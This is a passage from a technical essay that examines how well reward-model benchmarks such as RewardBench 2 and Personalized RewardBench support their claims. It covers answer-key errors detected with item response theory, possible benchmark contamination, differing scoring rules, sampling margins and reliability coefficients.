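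RMB is broader, with 37 helpfulness scenarios grouped into 12 tasks and 12 harmlessness scenarios ranging from privacy to indiscriminate weapons. Zhou and colleagues took most of the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had 14 language models answer them. GPT-4 then listed five key features of a good answer to each prompt and used them to score every answer. The researchers paired answers with different scores, producing about 17,000 pairs in total. Some harmlessness pairs contain two harmless answers, so the reward model has to judge which is better, not just distinguish refusing from complying.

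Starting from real conversations is a good way to describe a domain, and Malik and colleagues also used WildChat for most of their prompts. But both teams then filtered heavily. Zhou and colleagues removed long prompts, nearly all non-English prompts, and helpfulness prompts that a weak model had already answered well. This makes the benchmark harder, but the remaining prompts no longer reflect how often users make each kind of request.

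RMB's results also show how much the weights matter. Among its ten best reward models, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, so models better at one tended to be worse at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first for helpfulness but fourth overall, because the overall score weights the two equally. It would have come second if they had been weighted by their number of prompts. Without a domain description, there is no good reason to prefer one weighting to the other.

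### Benchmarks that fill some of the gaps

Newer benchmarks cover several of the empty rows. Malik and colleagues mention AgentRewardBench (2025), which tests automatic judges on records of what web agents did, and M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark built from translated RewardBench prompts. Translated prompts test whether a reward model can process other languages, but not whether its scores reflect what speakers of those languages consider polite or offensive. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces CARB, which tests cultural awareness in ten languages. CARB labels cultures by language, so Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture all count as Arabic, and it lists no cultures from Africa or South Asia.

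*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports the broadest test of reward models on moral and social questions. Five existing datasets on safety, ethics, moral norms and stereotypes were turned into pairs of answers, and 27 models were tested on them. For the 24 models with published scores on the first RewardBench, those scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the datasets that have labelled answers, so they predict that kind of social judgment quite well. The correlation was 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes, 0.52 with avoiding religious ones and −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. With only 24 models, the negative correlation could be chance, but a high RewardBench score still gives no assurance that a model avoids gender stereotypes.

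Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study also shows why item review matters. The five models they examined most closely seemed to do no better than chance on some ethical questions. They found that about half of the pairs in one subset joined unrelated texts, and that the prompt didn't tell the models what to judge. On properly matched pairs with a clear instruction, one model's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 99.6%. A blueprint would have listed "commonsense ethics" as covered even with the mismatched pairs, but experts who read the items would probably have noticed that many of them didn't test it.

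### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) addresses the last row of the blueprint, the needs of a particular user. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. The questions come from an existing dataset, LaMP-QA, which also records each user's earlier questions and a list of about five things the user wanted the answer to cover.

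For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had to write one answer that addressed the user's list and one that avoided it. Five annotators then rated all the answers from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote those they found unsatisfactory. For fit with the list, the answers meant to address it averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three subject areas, and those meant to avoid it averaged 1.44 to 1.49.

Ma and colleagues say that the two answers differ only in this respect, but their ratings don't quite support that. In society and culture, the worse answers averaged 4.30 for helpfulness and the better ones 4.97. A reward model could get some items right by scoring answers on general quality.

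Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, with 72.4%, 75.9% and 75.5% in the three areas. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, got 66.6%, 67.0% and 71.9%. These scores are hard to interpret as measures of personalization because, by default, the reward models receive no information about the user. They can only estimate what a typical person asking the question would want. Ma and colleagues similarly attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between what individual users want and what nearly everyone wants. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, which shows that the items have clear answers when the judge is told what the user wants.

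Knowing the user's history was much less useful than having the list. Adding a user's earlier questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. They did better when a separate model first used the history to predict the list, often better than with no information about the user. A test of personalization should probably use one of these settings. The default scores are better evidence of how well a model judges for users it knows nothing about.

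Ma and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts results in use. They tested six scalar reward models with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In the best-of-N test, each reward model picked one of 16 answers. In the other, they trained the policy with PPO using each reward model. A larger language model then graded the resulting answers against the users' lists. The table shows each reward model's average accuracy across the three areas and the average grades, from 0 to 100. Without any reward model, the policy's average grade was 13.6.

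| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Grade with best-of-16 | Grade after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 21.9 | 32.9 |

The benchmark ranked the best model first, but the model with the lowest accuracy came second in both tests. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalized benchmarks had lower correlations, ranging from 0.03 to 0.14. But a random ordering of the six models would do at least as well as this benchmark about a third of the time for best-of-N and about a quarter of the time for PPO.

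Ma and colleagues describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but six models are too few to show that. They reply that each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area, which makes the benchmark ranking precise. Having that many pairs doesn't make the relationship between the two rankings more certain, because that depends on the number of models.

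The reported NDCG for best-of-N, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking, is 0.92. With six models, any ranking that puts the best model first scores at least 0.90, so this figure adds little evidence. The PPO results need extra caution because training had no penalty for drifting from the original policy, and two of the six policies ended up worse than before training.

Personalized RewardBench is useful evidence that general reward models miss much of what individual users want. It doesn't yet show that choosing a reward model by its score on this benchmark would give those users better answers.

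### Whose preferences count

Most benchmarks have one answer key for everybody. In an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, so a model trained on the combined data learns to be direct. A benchmark whose key follows the majority would give that model full marks. Users can also be in the minority on several preferences at once, such as formality and level of detail, and then the model suits them badly on all of them.

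Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured whose opinions seven reward models reproduce. Elle had the models score every answer option for each question in a set of American opinion surveys, converted the scores to percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people overall much more closely than others, but the groups mostly fell in a similar order of closeness, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, whereas earlier research had found that language models tended towards liberal and educated groups.

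The method may explain some of this. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, which match any group whose members are evenly split. Several such models would rank the groups alike even if their scores reflected no group's opinions. The seven models are also old, mostly from 2023. The study still shows that a model can score well on a benchmark while nobody knows whose opinions it favours.

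Some biases can't show up in ranking accuracy. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Ranking accuracy only compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus for the prompt cancels out. It also cancels out in GRPO, a training method that compares answers within one prompt. But the reward model also favoured answers tailored to the demographic details in the prompt, and this preference does affect training, because it rewards the policy for treating groups differently.

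### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model's preferences come partly from the language model it is built on. Christian and other researchers asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer. A model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

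*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely, with 54 versions of the question and ten leading models from RewardBench. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized and was already present in the base models, before any preference training.

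The team then trained its own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 pairs largely removed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either and a third base model, Qwen. Another group's models, trained with a different method, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

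One-word answers are far from normal use, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer. But reward models near the top of the same leaderboard can differ consistently in their values, which matters for the domain inference. Policies trained with different reward models might give a user different advice about whether to move away from family for a better job, and a benchmark with items about triangles, tattoo guns and rainbow colours has none that would reveal this difference in advance.

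### Can a benchmark stick to defensible answers?

Malik and colleagues deliberately left out contested material. They built the Safety domain from an existing taxonomy of requests that a model should handle with care, and removed subjective matters and underspecified questions. They also preferred items with a right answer to records of what people liked, because such records make subjective preferences the target.

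Leaving out contested questions is reasonable in many ways. An answer key that took sides on abortion would give points for sharing the builders' politics. Errors are also easier to interpret when the correct answer is defensible, since a reward model that gives a higher score for calling an acute triangle obtuse is wrong by anyone's standards. No test has to cover everything, and a driving test without motorway driving is still a good test of driving in town.

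The charge of construct underrepresentation applies when people use the score to support a broader claim. One possible reply is that the skills go together, so a model that does well on defensible items will also do well on the rest. Malik and colleagues report some evidence for this. Across 17 reward models they trained, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 with scores on the human preference part of another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. But they deliberately trained some of the 17 on reversed preferences, and two of these did extremely badly on both benchmarks. Without those two, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.34. RewardBench 2 scores can therefore separate broken reward models from working ones in matters of preference, but they are a weak guide to which of two working models agrees better with people.

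The tattoo item shows that leaving out subjective matters also didn't remove every value judgment. Written rubrics make the Safety answer key consistent, but people who reject the rubrics would still disagree with it. The Safety score is best understood as a measure of conformity to one set of principles, and labeling it that way would make the benchmark clearer.

The domain inference therefore holds for a reward model's ability to pick the better answer in English when there are good grounds for calling it better, but not for aligned judgment in general. Adding contested questions with a single answer key would hide the problem, because somebody would still have to decide whose answer counts. It would be better to report how closely a model's choices match those of each of several groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a framework, HUMAINE, that could be used to collect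 this data. It recruits raters by demographic group in the United States and Britain and adjusts the results to census figures. Developers could then see which groups a reward model serves badly, and would have to decide openly whether that is acceptable.

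## Whether the answer keys and scoring rules are right

The scoring inference assumes that the answer key marks the better answer on each item, and that the scoring rule gives credit for choosing it. Mistakes in the key lower the scores of good judges and can raise the score of a reward model that has learned the same mistakes.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a reward model prefers the better answer on a share $a$ of two-answer items, and the key is wrong on a share $m$ of them. The model matches the key when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's mistakes, its ranking accuracy will be

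$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-m) + (1-a)m$$

With a true accuracy of 95% and 5% wrong keys, this gives 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. A perfect judge would score 95%. Gaps between models shrink by a factor of $1-2m$, so a true gap of 2 points would show up as 1.8. (With four answers per item, a mistaken judge is less likely to hit on the wrongly marked answer by luck, and the 90.5% becomes about 90.3%.)

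Wrong keys can distort a ranking when a model has learned them. Otherwise they do little harm to it, because every model loses points and the order stays the same. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and a model picks the better answer on 95% of the correctly keyed items and agrees with the key on all the others. It scores 0.9025 + 0.05, or 95.25%, while a perfect judge scores 95%. The model's true accuracy is only 90.25%.

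### Item response theory

Rereading thousands of items by hand is slow, so auditors look for suspicious answer keys in the pattern of models' answers. Their main tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Ranking accuracy treats all items alike, whereas item response theory uses the table of right and wrong answers to estimate both each test taker's ability and each item's properties.

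The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with an item in place of the rival answer. A test taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable.

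Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page shows a fit of this kind for 19 judges on 350 pairs of answers about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The lab fitted the model to 80% of the results and tested it on the rest. When given one correct and one incorrect result from the test portion, the model gave the correct one a higher probability of being correct about 75% of the time. One number per judge and one per item therefore predict the results fairly well, but far from perfectly.

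The four-parameter version adds three more numbers for each item:

$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(k_i(\theta - b_i)\big)$$

- $k_i$, the discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success changes with ability.
- $c_i$, the floor, is the chance that a very weak test taker has, for instance 0.5 when guessing between two answers.
- $d_i$, the ceiling, is the chance that an extremely strong test taker has.

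Exam researchers added the ceiling to allow for careless slips by able people. It is useful for auditing because "correct" in these formulas means "matches the key", and better judges match the key less often when it is wrong.

### An audit of 20,986 keys

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied this idea to 20,986 items from four benchmarks for reward models and judges and three sets of multiple-choice questions. (Land also co-authored RewardBench 2.) They collected answers from 114 models, including six reward models, and excluded models whose answers nearly duplicated another model's.

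They first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better. They then kept the abilities fixed and fitted two curves to every item. One curve has a ceiling of 1, so the chance of matching the key rises with ability, and the other has a ceiling of 0, so the chance falls. The suspicion score is the difference in how well they fit:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

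Here $\ell_i$ is the average logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to each model's observed result. Suppose two weak models match the key on an item and two strong models do not. A falling curve might give the four models chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of matching the key, for an average log probability of about −0.16. The best a rising curve can do is stay almost flat at 0.5, for an average of −0.69. The difference is +0.53, and any positive difference flags the item.

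Forcing the ceiling works better than reading off the fitted one. Nearly two-thirds of the fitted ceilings were almost exactly 1, so they are little use for ranking items. One mislabeled RewardBench 2 item had a fitted ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, even though stronger models did worse on it.

The method flagged 874 items, or 4.6% of the 19,164 it could use. Most of the others dropped out because all the generative models gave the same answer. These are the rates for each benchmark, added up from the counts that Land and Bikel give for its parts:

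| Benchmark | Items analysed | Items flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% |
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 165 | 6 | 3.6% |
| MATH, multiple-choice version | 4,861 | 21 | 0.4% |
| GSM8K, multiple-choice version | 1,296 | 5 | 0.4% |

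The two sets of maths questions have very few flags, probably because each question has a known final answer. RewardBench 2 has the highest flag rate of the benchmarks, perhaps partly because each item has three rival answers, any of which could be as good as the marked one. Among individual sections, the hard chat section of RM-Bench has the highest rate, with 32% of items flagged. It pairs a very short marked answer with a long, formatted one that contains an error.

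### What a flag is worth

To check the flags, Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to get a second judgment on every item. For each item, it received up to three arguments by strong models for the marked answer and up to three for the leading alternative. It then classified the key as wrong, correct or subjective, where "subjective" meant that both answers were acceptable.

Of the 200 most suspicious items that GPT-5.4 didn't call subjective, it judged 95% to have wrong keys. It called 81% of all 874 flagged items wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items is about 550, so the method probably missed nearly half of the doubtful keys.

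The check may not be independent, because the method flags an item when strong models' answers differ from the key, and GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model reading other strong models' arguments. Taking GPT-5.4 out of the panel of 114 left the ranking of items almost unchanged, so the ranking depends little on its own answers. But removing it doesn't address the case where strong models make the same error. The method would then flag a correct key, and GPT-5.4 would confirm the flag.

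The GPQA items show how a correct key could be flagged. Experts wrote and checked those questions, and Land and Bikel counted all the keys as correct, yet six were flagged. On such items, weak models guess while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong answer, and the results look just like those from a wrong key.

People reviewed the roughly 520 items outside GPQA with scores above 0.05, and they sometimes disagreed with GPT-5.4. One RewardBench 2 prompt requires at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. The answer marked correct has seven valid ones and its closest rival has eight, so neither meets the requirement. GPT-5.4 had labeled the key correct, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts.

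In the RewardBench 2 domain that tests precise instructions, 21% of items were flagged, compared with 7% to 10% in the other four domains. Programs checked whether answers followed those instructions, and language models are often bad at counting. Some flagged items do have wrong keys, but in others the marked answer obeys the instruction best and most models preferred a more fluent one. The 21% is therefore weaker evidence of bad keys than the 10% for factuality, where the original labels came from language models.

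The 10.1% figure is best read as a rough estimate of the share of answer keys across all of RewardBench 2 that should be rechecked. The share that are plainly wrong is probably lower, but nobody has published a confirmed figure.

Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the key works nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. With only seven models in the panel, precision in the top 100 falls from 98% to 71%. So a benchmark's builders could run a useful check before release if they had answers from a few dozen varied models.

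Both methods also assume that one overall ability explains the answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, which also uses answer patterns to select questions for expert review, relies on a similar assumption. This assumption is only roughly true of reward models. In the audit, reward models did better on preference benchmarks than their overall ability would predict, and worse on factual multiple-choice questions.

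### Where bad keys come from

Errors in answer keys most often come from the rule a benchmark's builders used to create the labels. RewardBench took some of its harder chat items from an older dataset in which GPT-4 had graded answers out of 10. One item is a question about business etiquette in Japan. The answer marked as better is a list of 13 points, including the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, which is nearly the opposite of the truth. The other answer is short and accurate. The key favors the longer answer because GPT-4 had given it the higher grade.

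RewardBench 2 has similar cases. In one, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*, and the key ranks a refusal on copyright grounds above harmless fan fiction.

Other errors start in an older dataset and carry over into every later one. A JudgeBench item asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls along a curve from a height of 180 metres. The answer in the original calculus problem was 209.1 metres. When another team turned the problem into a ten-option question for the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the answer key listed 198.7. JudgeBench copied that key, so a judge gets the point for preferring an answer of 198.7 to one of 202.7, although both are wrong.

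Some items have no single best answer. One RewardBench item is a request for a slogan for an environmental charity, and the key marks a plain slogan as better than a more poetic one. In an RM-Bench item, the two answers contain identical code and differ only in the text around it. Such pairs do little harm in training data, where the noise averages out over many examples, but in a benchmark each one arbitrarily raises or lowers a reward model's score.

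Manual checking catches only some of these problems. Malik and colleagues checked every maths item in RewardBench 2 by hand, but the answer marked correct for one algebra problem still confuses the constants $c$ and $C$. Every general-purpose model in the audit rejected that answer.

Land and Bikel have published the flagged items, so developers can rescore a reward model without them. Deleting them all automatically would be a mistake, because it would remove the items on which strong models disagree with the key, including any where the key is right. The benchmark would then become more of a test of agreement with today's strong models. Having people decide each case would avoid this, and the 139 items flagged in RewardBench 2 are few enough to review by hand.

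### The leading model agrees with the mistakes

Wrong answer keys can help detect contamination, which happens when test items get into a model's training data, because a model that has memorized the keys may repeat their errors. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines contamination to include paraphrases and translations of the items, which a search for exact matches would miss.

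The audit found one outlier among the reward models on the preference benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, agreed with the suspect keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It behaved normally on the factual multiple-choice questions.

Land and Bikel leave open two explanations, accidental contamination and over-optimization for particular benchmarks. Contamination is possible because Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same kinds of material. Over-optimization can happen even if no test item enters the training set, because a public benchmark can influence how people generate new preference data and which version of a model they release.

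Neither explanation is easy to test. Skywork released the training data for its earlier reward models but not for this one, so outsiders can't search it for the flagged items. Liu and colleagues say that in the first stage of their work they chose between versions of the model by their accuracy on the team's own human-checked data, which counts somewhat against over-optimization. They also call RewardBench 2 newly released, so they had little time to tune for it, though the older benchmarks had been public for longer.

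The models may also have agreed with the suspect keys without having seen them. Of the 842 flagged items in the four preference benchmarks, 596 come from RM-Bench, where many of the suspect keys favour a very short answer over a detailed one with a small error. A reward model that is unusually insensitive to length and formatting would agree with many of those keys, and Liu and colleagues report that their models resist such biases. Separate results for each benchmark would help to show whether this explains the agreement.

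If the extra 40 points of agreement also held for the flagged items in RewardBench 2, they would be worth between about 1.5 and 4 points of the overall score, depending on whether one counts only the most suspicious items or all of them. The model leads the runner-up by only 2 points, so the audit gives reason to doubt which model should rank first, although the estimate is rough and some of the flagged keys are right.

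Contamination can add much more in other settings. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data included three copies of six whole benchmarks averaged 53.3 on them, compared with 42.5 when it was trained on a similar amount of clean data. The exposure was deliberate and heavy, and the task was solving problems rather than judging answers, so this gap shows a possible effect of contamination more than a typical one.

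Benchmark builders can limit the problem of leaked test data in several ways. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists hidden answers, encryption, canary strings (unique markers that make leaked test data easy to find), detection after the fact, and benchmarks that keep adding new items. Researchers who use existing benchmarks have fewer options. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a leaderboard that excludes reward models known to have trained on similar data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses benchmarks that came out no earlier than a month before its base model, which protects against leaks into the base model but not into preference data added later.

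### One benchmark name, several scoring rules

Even with a perfect answer key, a score depends on the scoring rule. Published results labeled "RewardBench 2" use at least three different rules.

In the official version, the correct answer has to beat three others, and the Ties domain makes up a sixth of the total. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, left out Ties and scored every other item as three separate pairs. Li and colleagues also left out Ties and used pairs, but gave credit for an item only if the correct answer won all three.

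| Rule | Score from coin flips | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four, plus Ties (Malik and colleagues) | 25% outside Ties | 84.1 for the leader, 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Separate pairs (Lai and colleagues) | 50% | 82.7 to 93.4, with 90.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| All three pairs (Li and colleagues) | 12.5% | 44.1 to 72.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores under two of the rules differ by more than 10 points. Leaving out Ties explains almost none of the gap, since the model averages 79.2 over the other five official domains. Weighting those domains by their number of prompts would raise the average only to 80.4. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from scoring by pairs, because a judge that ranks the correct answer second out of four gets no credit under the official rule but wins two of the three pairs. Differences in the prompts given to the judge may also contribute.

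If a reward model gives each answer a single number, an answer wins all three of its pairs exactly when it has the highest score of the four, so Li and colleagues' rule matches the official one except on Ties. The two rules can differ for a generative reward model, because the model may apply different standards to different pairs.

Leaving out Ties also changes the order of the models. The leader's advantage over the runner-up would grow from 2.0 points to 4.2, and another Skywork model, built on Qwen3-8B, would rise from sixth place to third. Either choice is reasonable. Lai and colleagues excluded Ties because it was designed for scalar reward models, but a developer who plans to use RLHF may care about what it tests.

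Comparing scores across papers is risky. A developer who sees 90.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one table and 84.1 for Skywork's model in another might easily choose Gemini, even though it scores 4.6 points lower than Skywork's model under the official scoring rule.

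## Whether other items would give the same result

The leading model's score of 84.1 on RewardBench 2 describes its choices on 1,865 prompts. Developers care more about how the model would do on a new set of prompts, and inferring this from the score is called the generalization inference. Kane, whom Freiesleben and Zezulka quote, thought that almost every interpretation of a test score needs this inference, because almost all of them apply to more than the questions on the test.

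### Three conditions

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are jointly enough for the inference:

1. The model is independent of the test items, so the developer hasn't trained on them, for example.
2. The items are independent draws from one population.
3. There are enough items for the average over them to be close to the average over the whole population.

The conditions don't have to hold perfectly. If developers have adjusted their models in response to earlier scores, the benchmark can still give a usable estimate, but the margin of error may be much wider.

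RewardBench 2 had a fairly strong case for independence at first, because most of its prompts were unpublished. However, its 450 Safety prompts came from an older public dataset. Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with 20 widely used language model tests, but that check didn't cover reward models' training data. Now that the prompts and answer keys are public, independence is harder to assume for each new model. It is already doubtful for the top-ranked model, which agreed unusually often with suspect answer keys.

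A curated benchmark can't fully meet the sampling condition. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and cut them to 1,865. They kept a maths prompt only if a pool of language models produced one correct answer and three wrong ones, which excluded questions that all the models got right. In Factuality, they removed about 30% of the items because two language models disagreed about the answers. The remaining items represent questions that would pass the same filters, and those questions are probably clearer than the ones users typically ask.

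The answers are also a sample, drawn from 20 language models, and a different 20 might have favoured different reward models. In a test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. More reassuringly, when they built the Factuality items in several ways, the scores correlated at more than 0.85.

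### How much the scores could vary

The effect of the number of items is easy to calculate. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The leading model got 66.3% on the 160 prompts with precise instructions. The 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.663 \times 0.337/160}$, or about 7 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from 59% to 74%. If someone repeated the test with many new sets of prompts, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

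| Domain | Prompts | Leader's score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | ±3.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | ±7.3 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | ±6.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | ±1.7 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | ±1.1 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | ±7.6 |
| Average of the six | 1,865 | 84.1 | ±2.1 |

The Ties margin is approximate because it treats a composite score as a simple proportion. The margin for the average is one-sixth of the square root of the sum of the six squared domain margins.

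Because the domains have equal weight, the three smallest cause about 91% of the uncertainty in the average while holding less than a quarter of the prompts. Doubling the prompts in those three would take 445 new ones and reduce the overall margin to about ±1.6, while doubling the prompts in the other three would take 1,420 and leave it at about ±2.1.

These margins only cover luck in which items ended up on the test, not wrong answer keys or a biased selection of prompts. They are also too narrow if items come in clusters. For example, if several prompts contain the same constraint, such as avoiding a particular letter, a model that can't check that constraint may miss all of them.

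### Comparing two models

The leader is 2.0 points ahead of the runner-up. Because both models judged the same items, it is better to compare them on the items where their results differ. If the two scores came from separate tests, the difference would have a margin of error of about ±3.0, and the lead could easily be luck.

On Math, the leader got 142 of the 183 items right and the runner-up got 133. If the two models' results differed on only nine items, with the leader right on all nine, luck would be a poor explanation, because nine coin tosses all land the same way only about 0.4% of the time. If their results differed on 49 items, with the leader right on 29 and the runner-up on 20, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Both cases give the same totals, so nobody can tell from the leaderboard which one applies.

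*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for coding agents, applies the same idea to average scores. It computes the difference between two agents' scores on each task, then resamples the tasks 2,000 times to get an interval for the average difference. It also randomly flips the signs of the differences 20,000 times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. The same method would work for RewardBench 2 if it resampled items within each domain. Stanford AIMS Lab's item-by-item results provide data for many such comparisons.

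Repeating a test on the same items shows how much a generative reward model's verdicts vary from run to run, but not how the model would do on other items.

The top score among more than a hundred models is also likely to be somewhat lucky, and would probably fall a little on fresh items even without contamination. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) sensibly treats the top systems on its leaderboard as a group that the data can't separate. That would suit RewardBench 2 as well, at least until someone runs paired tests on the top few models.

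### What a reliability coefficient describes

Educational testers often summarize the consistency of scores with a reliability coefficient. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between test takers:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

A common estimate for tests with right-or-wrong items is KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson. For $K$ items, it is

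$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of test takers who get item $j$ right and $s^2$ is the variance of their total scores. It is high when people who do well on some items also tend to do well on the others.

Researchers have begun to calculate such coefficients from the verdicts of language model judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why the result isn't a property of the judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points each. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was a mediocre 0.5223. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would have given those verdicts, and their KR-20 was almost the same, at 0.5231.

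The near match is partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. If the errors had been independent, the coefficient would have averaged about 0.47. But Zhu's simulations support the broader point. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. With only one judge and one set of instructions, there is no way to separate the judge's errors from real differences between answers.

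On a reward model benchmark, the reward models are the test takers, so KR-20 would measure how well the items distinguish among the models in a particular group. It would change with the group, and it would not show how dependable any one model's score is. In a rough calculation for RewardBench 2, sampling error gives each average score a variance of about 1.2 squared points. The scores of the 21 models in Malik and colleagues' table of top performers have a variance of 9.7, which gives a reliability of about $1 - 1.2/9.7$, or 0.88. The reliability is about 0.66 for the top five models alone, and above 0.99 for the 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained for their RLHF experiments, including three deliberately bad ones. It is lowest for the top models, which are the ones developers choose between.

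Generalizability theory extends this approach by dividing the error according to its source, such as items or judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to benchmarks on which language models rate chatbots' answers, using 350,000 ratings. In simplified form, the reliability of the chatbots' scores is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{si}^2/n_i + \sigma_{sj}^2/n_j + \dots}$$

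Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the real variance between chatbots. The terms $\sigma_{si}^2$ and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measure how much the chatbots' relative standing changes from item to item and from judge to judge, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of items and judges. Adding items reduces every source of error except $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$, so a benchmark with one judge has a ceiling on its reliability. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, Anand put this ceiling at 0.60 for a panel that included weak and outdated judges and at 0.80 for a panel of current ones.

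The same applies when a model writes the answer key. If GPT-4's judgments happen to match those of some reward models more than others, doubling the number of pairs it labelled for RMB would preserve those models' advantage. Adding a second labeller would help more. Anand also found that the ceiling rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers directly instead of rating each one separately. RMB's pairs come from separate ratings, so they probably don't benefit much from this.

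The formula also lets benchmark designers plan a benchmark before paying for it. Testers call such a projection a D-study, and the calculation above about doubling the small domains is a simple example. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends first running a small pilot study, covering the factors that will vary in practice, to find which cause the most error.

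### Do scores survive rewording?

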